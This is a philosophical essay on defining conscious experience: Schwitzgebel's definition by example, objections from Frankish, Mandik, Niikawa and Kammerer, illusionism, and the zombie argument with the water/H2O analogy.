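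Many other features would fit the same cases, such as being conscious and within 30 miles of the earth's surface, or being available to the global workspace. Schwitzgebel tells his readers not to be so clever and to take the feature that "kind of smacks you in the face". When he used a blue pen to draw rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter, he could rely on her not to conclude that only blue shapes can be rectangles.

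Schwitzgebel adds that the definition must leave room to wonder about unclear cases, such as whether a snail feels anything when someone touches its eyestalk. The answer would be yes by definition if "experience" meant sensitivity to stimuli, and no by definition if it meant something that one can report by sophisticated introspection. He means neither. For the same reason, he doesn't list the feeling of your feet in your shoes when you aren't attending to them as an example.

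Schwitzgebel requires only that the definition not settle in advance whether experience is a certain function of the brain. Someone might later prove that it is. Similarly, a student can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis, and then find that it never does. The equation can be rewritten as y = (x − 1)² + 1, and a square is never negative, so y is always at least 1.

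### Whether sorting the cases already takes the concept

The definition would be circular if only people who already understood "experience" could tell what the examples were meant to illustrate. Schwitzgebel uses the words "experience" and "conscious" to describe some of the examples, but he says that the words only help readers find them and aren't part of the definition.

Leaving the words out makes the example ambiguous. "What happens when you press your palms against your closed eyes" also covers the pressure on the eyeballs and the firing of cells in the retina. To know what Schwitzgebel means, a reader has to try it and notice the colours. The definition isn't circular, because the reader has to have the experience and be able to attend to it but doesn't need the word or a prior definition. Schwitzgebel compares this to teaching the word "pink" to someone whose language has no such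 word. The teacher shows her a pink pen and a pink shirt, then some reds and pale blues that don't count. She needs colour vision to learn from these examples, but she doesn't need to know already what "pink" means.

Definition by example works only for a certain audience. A colour-blind person can learn from other people that ham and cherry blossoms are pink, and may sort many things correctly without knowing how pink looks. A program might similarly learn from human writing to put toothache on one list and digestion on the other. Sorting the cases correctly therefore doesn't prove that a person or program has picked up the concept in the way Schwitzgebel intended.

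The negative cases raise a different difficulty, because nobody can notice the absence of an experience in quite the way they notice colours. Readers can check that they feel nothing of their fingernails growing, but they can't as easily check that nobody has any experience of a masked picture, and researchers have found it hard to rule out a faint glimpse. Schwitzgebel offers a remedy in case panpsychism is true and experience is far more widespread than people think. If some negative cases turn out to include experience, the word "experience" can still stand for the feature that the positive cases have and that people *falsely assumed* the negative cases lacked.

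### One obvious feature, or several

The definition also fails if the positive cases have nothing important in common. Frankish later pressed this point in an imaginary conversation. *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes, 2023) summarises his point that an ordinary person has no real answer when asked what their experiences have in common. Seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain. Schwitzgebel answered that the word can stand for *whatever* the examples have in common. This seems a fair answer about understanding the word, because people know what furniture is even though they find it hard to say what tables and lamps share.

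But a feature can seem obvious and single without being so. The Florentine experimenters could sort hot things from cold ones, and would probably have said that one obvious feature separated them, but they were dealing with two quantities, heat and temperature. If people sort the cases alike, that is good evidence that they share a concept, but weaker evidence that the concept picks out just one thing. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he is committed to both claims, and calls the second substantive but not dubious.

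Access is the most serious rival to experience as the feature that the positive examples share. Readers can attend to, remember and describe every positive case, since otherwise they couldn't use it as an example, so no list of familiar cases could include an experience that its owner had no access to. The list also contains no case of access without experience, and Block had to invent the superblindsighter to provide one. The examples alone therefore don't separate experience from access. Schwitzgebel separates them by requiring that one can wonder whether a creature has experiences it can't report. That requirement rules out access as the *meaning* of "experience", but experience might still turn out to be a kind of access.

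### A circle of technical terms

The philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that this debate is about a clear idea. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), he observes that mathematicians and physicists introduce technical terms with explicit definitions, while philosophers of mind explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "feely" and "what-it's-like", which are technical terms too. "Feely", for example, doesn't have its ordinary meaning, because it also has to cover the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. These terms are explained by one another and have few links to ordinary language. Mandik later called them "secret codes for one another" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*).

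Mandik and Stoljar disagree about whether Nagel's phrase is ordinary English. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, and listeners understand them. But Mandik thinks only philosophers go from "what it's like" to "there is something it's like", and he sees little evidence that the singers mean a special property of mental states. Stoljar takes the phrase to be ordinary English. If Stoljar is right, there is at least one way out of the circle of definitions, although it relies on the word "feels".

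Mandik concedes that people who believe in phenomenal properties can also define them by pointing inward, at their own experience, without contradicting themselves. But he worries that they may not all be pointing at the same thing. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of people who each have a box that only they can look into. They all call what is inside a "beetle", even though the boxes might contain different things, or nothing.

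Mandik recommends neither affirming nor denying that phenomenal properties exist, which he calls qualia quietism. He has no objection to "experience" or "conscious" if people use them for functions. His complaint is strong against defining "phenomenal" by "qualitative", but weaker against Schwitzgebel, who gives examples in ordinary words. The beetle worry remains, but people's behaviour gives some reason to think that the boxes have similar contents, as it does with "glee".

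### Whether the definition takes sides

Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, disagrees with Mandik that the technical terms are empty. He thinks people learn the idea these terms express through what he calls the phenomenality language game, in which they think about how coffee smells, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, and hear that science has found colours to be "really" in the mind. They also add theories, such as that experiences are private and impossible to describe. Frankish says the resulting idea may be incoherent but has enough content for him to deny that anything fits it, a denial called *illusionism*. Illusionists accept that people see, suffer and dream, but hold that introspection misleads people about what these states are like.

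Frankish therefore accepts Schwitzgebel's definition. He agrees that the positive cases share a feature, but he thinks the feature may just be whatever makes people judge that they have phenomenal properties. Since the definition fits his own view, he says that Schwitzgebel has given a neutral description of what a theory should explain, not the substantive concept needed to answer the dilemma.

Schwitzgebel had argued that a disposition to make such judgments can't be what he means, because one can wonder whether a snail has experiences without making any judgments about them. He is right about what the word means, but Frankish can still be right about what the feature turns out to be, just as the student can wonder about the curve before doing the algebra. The definition's neutrality seems an advantage because it lets Frankish and his opponents disagree about the same thing.

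Niikawa goes further and argues that the two sides disagree mainly about a definition. He starts from the claim that people feel some way when they have a headache, which he thinks even illusionists accept. He then asks what happens if one adds conditions to the definition of phenomenal consciousness.

| Condition added to "there is some way the person feels" | Can one reasonably doubt that anything meets it? |
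|---|---|
| The feeling is what people point to when they attend inwardly | No |
| It *seems* different from anything physical or functional | No, unless zombies turn out to be inconceivable |
| It *is* different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| It includes colours, tastes and smells | No |
| It is indescribable, non-representational or knowable only by its owner | Yes |
| If it seems to people that they feel something, then they do | It depends on whether the definition also includes one of the two doubtful conditions |

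According to Niikawa, illusionists include the third condition in the definition and their opponents don't. This would explain why each side finds the other baffling. Agreeing to leave the condition out wouldn't end every dispute, because people could still disagree about whether headaches meet it, as Niikawa acknowledges.

Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla*, defends illusionism by arguing that supposedly innocent definitions are "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". If so, readers who follow Schwitzgebel's instructions will pick up a concept that includes a problematic assumption, although he never states it. But a false belief that comes with a word need not be part of its meaning. People who thought that whales were fish still used "whale" for whales. Deciding between Kammerer and Schwitzgebel requires knowing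 whether the problematic assumption is essential to the concept, which is much like Lewis's problem of which platitudes are compulsory.

### The zombie argument

If experience were definable by Lewis's method, anything with the right pattern of causes and effects would have it. Many people think that such a definition would leave out the experience itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this in 1996, using zombies. Applied to functional definitions, it goes as follows:

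1. A zombie is conceivable. One can imagine, without contradiction, a being that has all the functional states of a conscious person but no experience.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is possible.
3. Such a zombie is therefore possible.
4. If a functional definition captured experience, anything that met it would have experience, and such a zombie would be impossible.
5. No functional definition captures experience.

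Chalmers's own zombies match people atom for atom, because he is arguing against the view that everything is physical. The argument about function only requires zombies that match people in function. Someone might think that experience depends on living brain tissue, so that a silicon copy of a person's functions would be a zombie but an exact physical copy wouldn't. That person could accept the whole argument above and still believe that experience is physical.

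If the first premise is true and people can describe a zombie without contradicting themselves, then "experience" doesn't *mean* the same as any description of functions. But a definition can differ from a word in meaning and still pick out the same thing, as "the liquid made of H2O molecules" does for "water". The argument therefore also needs the second premise to show that function doesn't determine who has experience.

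Other thought experiments make the first premise seem more plausible. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything a completed science could tell her about colour vision, but has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, her knowledge of functions left something out. Other philosophers imagine two people with the same functional states, one of whom sees red where the other sees green.

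Real theories of the brain can prompt the same thought. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that experience depends on brain cells firing together 35 to 75 times a second. Block explains how this might help the brain track which features belong to which object. When someone sees a red square moving right and a blue circle moving left, different areas of the brain respond to colour, shape and movement. Cells that represent the same object might fire in step, which would keep the red with the square. But Block doesn't see how this would explain why seeing red is like anything at all, or why 110 times a second wouldn't do just as well. He asks why there couldn't be brains just like ours whose owners had no experience, though he doesn't claim that there could be. Chalmers calls explaining why and how physical processes give rise to experience "the hard problem".

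### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

A vague picture isn't enough to support the first premise. The student can picture the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 dipping below the axis because the picture leaves out the algebra that makes this impossible. Someone who pictures a zombie may also be leaving out facts that make zombies impossible.

The zombie has to be functionally identical to a conscious person. When it has toothache, it winces, can't concentrate, rings the dentist and remembers the night as a terrible one. It says the pain is real, and nothing in its reasoning or behaviour suggests it is lying. Block's superblindsighter is easier to imagine only because he says he sees nothing, which means he isn't a functional copy of a sighted person. A functionalist can argue that anyone who held all the details of the zombie in mind at once would find no pain left to take away. Niikawa mentions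 that the philosopher Eric Marcus has argued that zombies are inconceivable.

Rosenthal and Weisberg object that these thought experiments ask people to imagine a finished science of the mind, which nobody can do, so people's intuitions about what it would leave out show only what they find puzzling now. This objection applies most clearly to Mary, who is supposed to know all of that science.

Defenders of the argument can point out that one line of algebra exposes the student's mistake, while nobody has found a similar contradiction in the idea of a zombie. That makes the weaker conclusion, about meaning, quite plausible, because if "experience" meant the same as a functional description, people who understood both should be able to tell. The stronger conclusion requires that a zombie remain conceivable to someone who knew all the relevant facts, which nobody is in a position to check.

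### The illusionist's reply

Illusionists can accept both premises. They think that people have no phenomenal properties, so they can accept that a being could have all of a person's functional states without them. On their view, the argument shows that functional definitions leave out something that nobody has.

Frankish explains the illusion by comparison with a Gregundrum, a solid, gappy object that looks from one angle like a Penrose triangle, a shape that can't exist. People who see it from that angle represent it as something impossible, yet their mistake lets them tell Gregundra from other objects. Introspection might similarly represent complicated brain activity as a simple inner feel, because a simple picture is more useful. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a similar theory, in which the brain keeps a rough model of its own attention. When people consult this model, they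 seem to find a private inner grasp of things, and they report having one.

The obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. A person can seem to see water on a hot road when there is none, but it is hard to understand how someone could seem to be in agony without something feeling awful. Balog rejects illusionism in *Illusionism's discontent*, and Frankish quotes her calling it "utterly implausible". He replies that "seeming" needn't involve a feel and can consist in representing or judging that one has a certain feel.

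Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism*, accepts that consciousness is an illusion but argues that illusionism gives people no evidence for their judgments. Someone who closes their eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch judges that there is one. If there is no red patch in the mind or the brain, the judgment has a cause but no reason. Frankish answers that a misrepresentation can still track something real, as with the Gregundrum. That may explain why the judgment is useful, but the oddity Tartaglia describes remains, because to the person the red patch seems to be the reason.

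Illusionism is easier to accept if illusionists deny only the more ambitious claims about experience, such as that it is non-physical. They would then agree, as Niikawa thinks they do, that a headache feels some way to the person who has it. But the zombie argument then applies again, because one can ask whether a headache would also feel that way to a functional copy of the person. Illusionists have to answer yes, as functionalists do.

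### Water and H2O

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from identities that scientists have discovered. Water is H2O, so nothing without hydrogen and oxygen could be water, yet before modern chemistry people could easily conceive of water without them. If experience is a certain functional process in the same way that water is H2O, zombies are conceivable but impossible.

Rosenthal and Weisberg use the comparison to explain why the hard problem seems so hard. They distinguish an *inscrutable* concept of consciousness, which implies that nobody can explain consciousness except in terms that already involve it, from a *scrutable* one, which leaves such an explanation possible. People who start with an inscrutable concept will find that every theory leaves consciousness out, because they have defined it as what theories leave out. They also argue that intuition alone can't show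 how water could be H2O either. If people now find it obvious that water is H2O, it is because they have learned some chemistry. Rosenthal and Weisberg expect an accepted theory of consciousness to change intuitions in the same way, one step at a time. Nobody tries to explain animals directly in terms of atoms, and they think it equally unreasonable to expect an explanation of experience directly in terms of brain cells.

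They count Block among the philosophers with an inscrutable concept, but he doesn't fit that description very well. He believes that experience isn't a functional property and that he can't define it without circularity, but he also allows that its scientific nature may have something to do with information processing. Schwitzgebel's definition is scrutable because it leaves open what experience will turn out to be. Defining experience with synonyms is circular, and defining it by example requires pointing to cases, but neither fact shows that experience is beyond explanation. People could once only point to water, too, and they later learned what it was made of.

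### How experience differs from water

Defenders of the second premise reply that experience is unlike water. When people imagine water without H2O, they are imagining some other clear liquid that looks and tastes like water. Such a liquid may well be possible, and their only mistake is calling it water.

This explanation doesn't carry over to pain. Something can look like water without being water, but the feeling of pain seems to be the pain itself. So when people imagine a zombie with toothache, we can't say that they have really imagined a being that is in pain but doesn't feel it. Niikawa discusses a cautious form of this idea, in which people may be wrong about which experience they are having, but if it seems to them that they are having some experience, they are having one.

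The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that experience isn't a brain process or a function. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that a painful feeling may be essential to conscious pain, but deny that having the feeling reveals the whole nature of pain. The feeling and a brain process might be one thing that people know about in two ways. Many materialists develop this idea by saying that people have special concepts for their own experiences. In *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk*, Papineau (2003) defends such concepts and tries to explain what he calls the "intuition of distinctness", the strong impression that experiences must be something other than brain states. In Balog's version, a concept of an experience partly consists of that experience. Someone can therefore think about a pain by using the pain itself, and no scientific description will seem to be about the same thing.

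Tartaglia objects that many such accounts make these concepts too empty. The concepts are supposed to pick out an experience without describing it, but when he looks at a flower and thinks about the red he is aware of, it seems to him to be something inner and quite unlike a brain state. Frankish objects instead that Balog explains why experience might seem non-physical but not how it could be physical. One could answer that nobody has to explain an identity, since a thing can't fail to be itself. Jesse Prinz comes close to this when he says that scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them. But Frankish expects more, and the case of water supports him. Chemistry explains why H2O is liquid at room temperature, freezes in winter and dissolves salt. People first recognised water by these properties, and each is a matter of what water does.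 The zombie argument is persuasive because people seem to recognise pain by how it feels, and not only by what it does.

Rosenthal and Weisberg would say that this is how things look before there is a theory. They may be right, but a theory of experience will be harder to establish than the chemistry of water was. Chemists could weigh the hydrogen and oxygen they got from water, whereas consciousness researchers depend largely on what people report. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, treats this limited access as a separate problem from the feeling of mystery. A good theory might leave experience as puzzling as before, and two theories might explain every report equally well but disagree about whether the snail has experiences.
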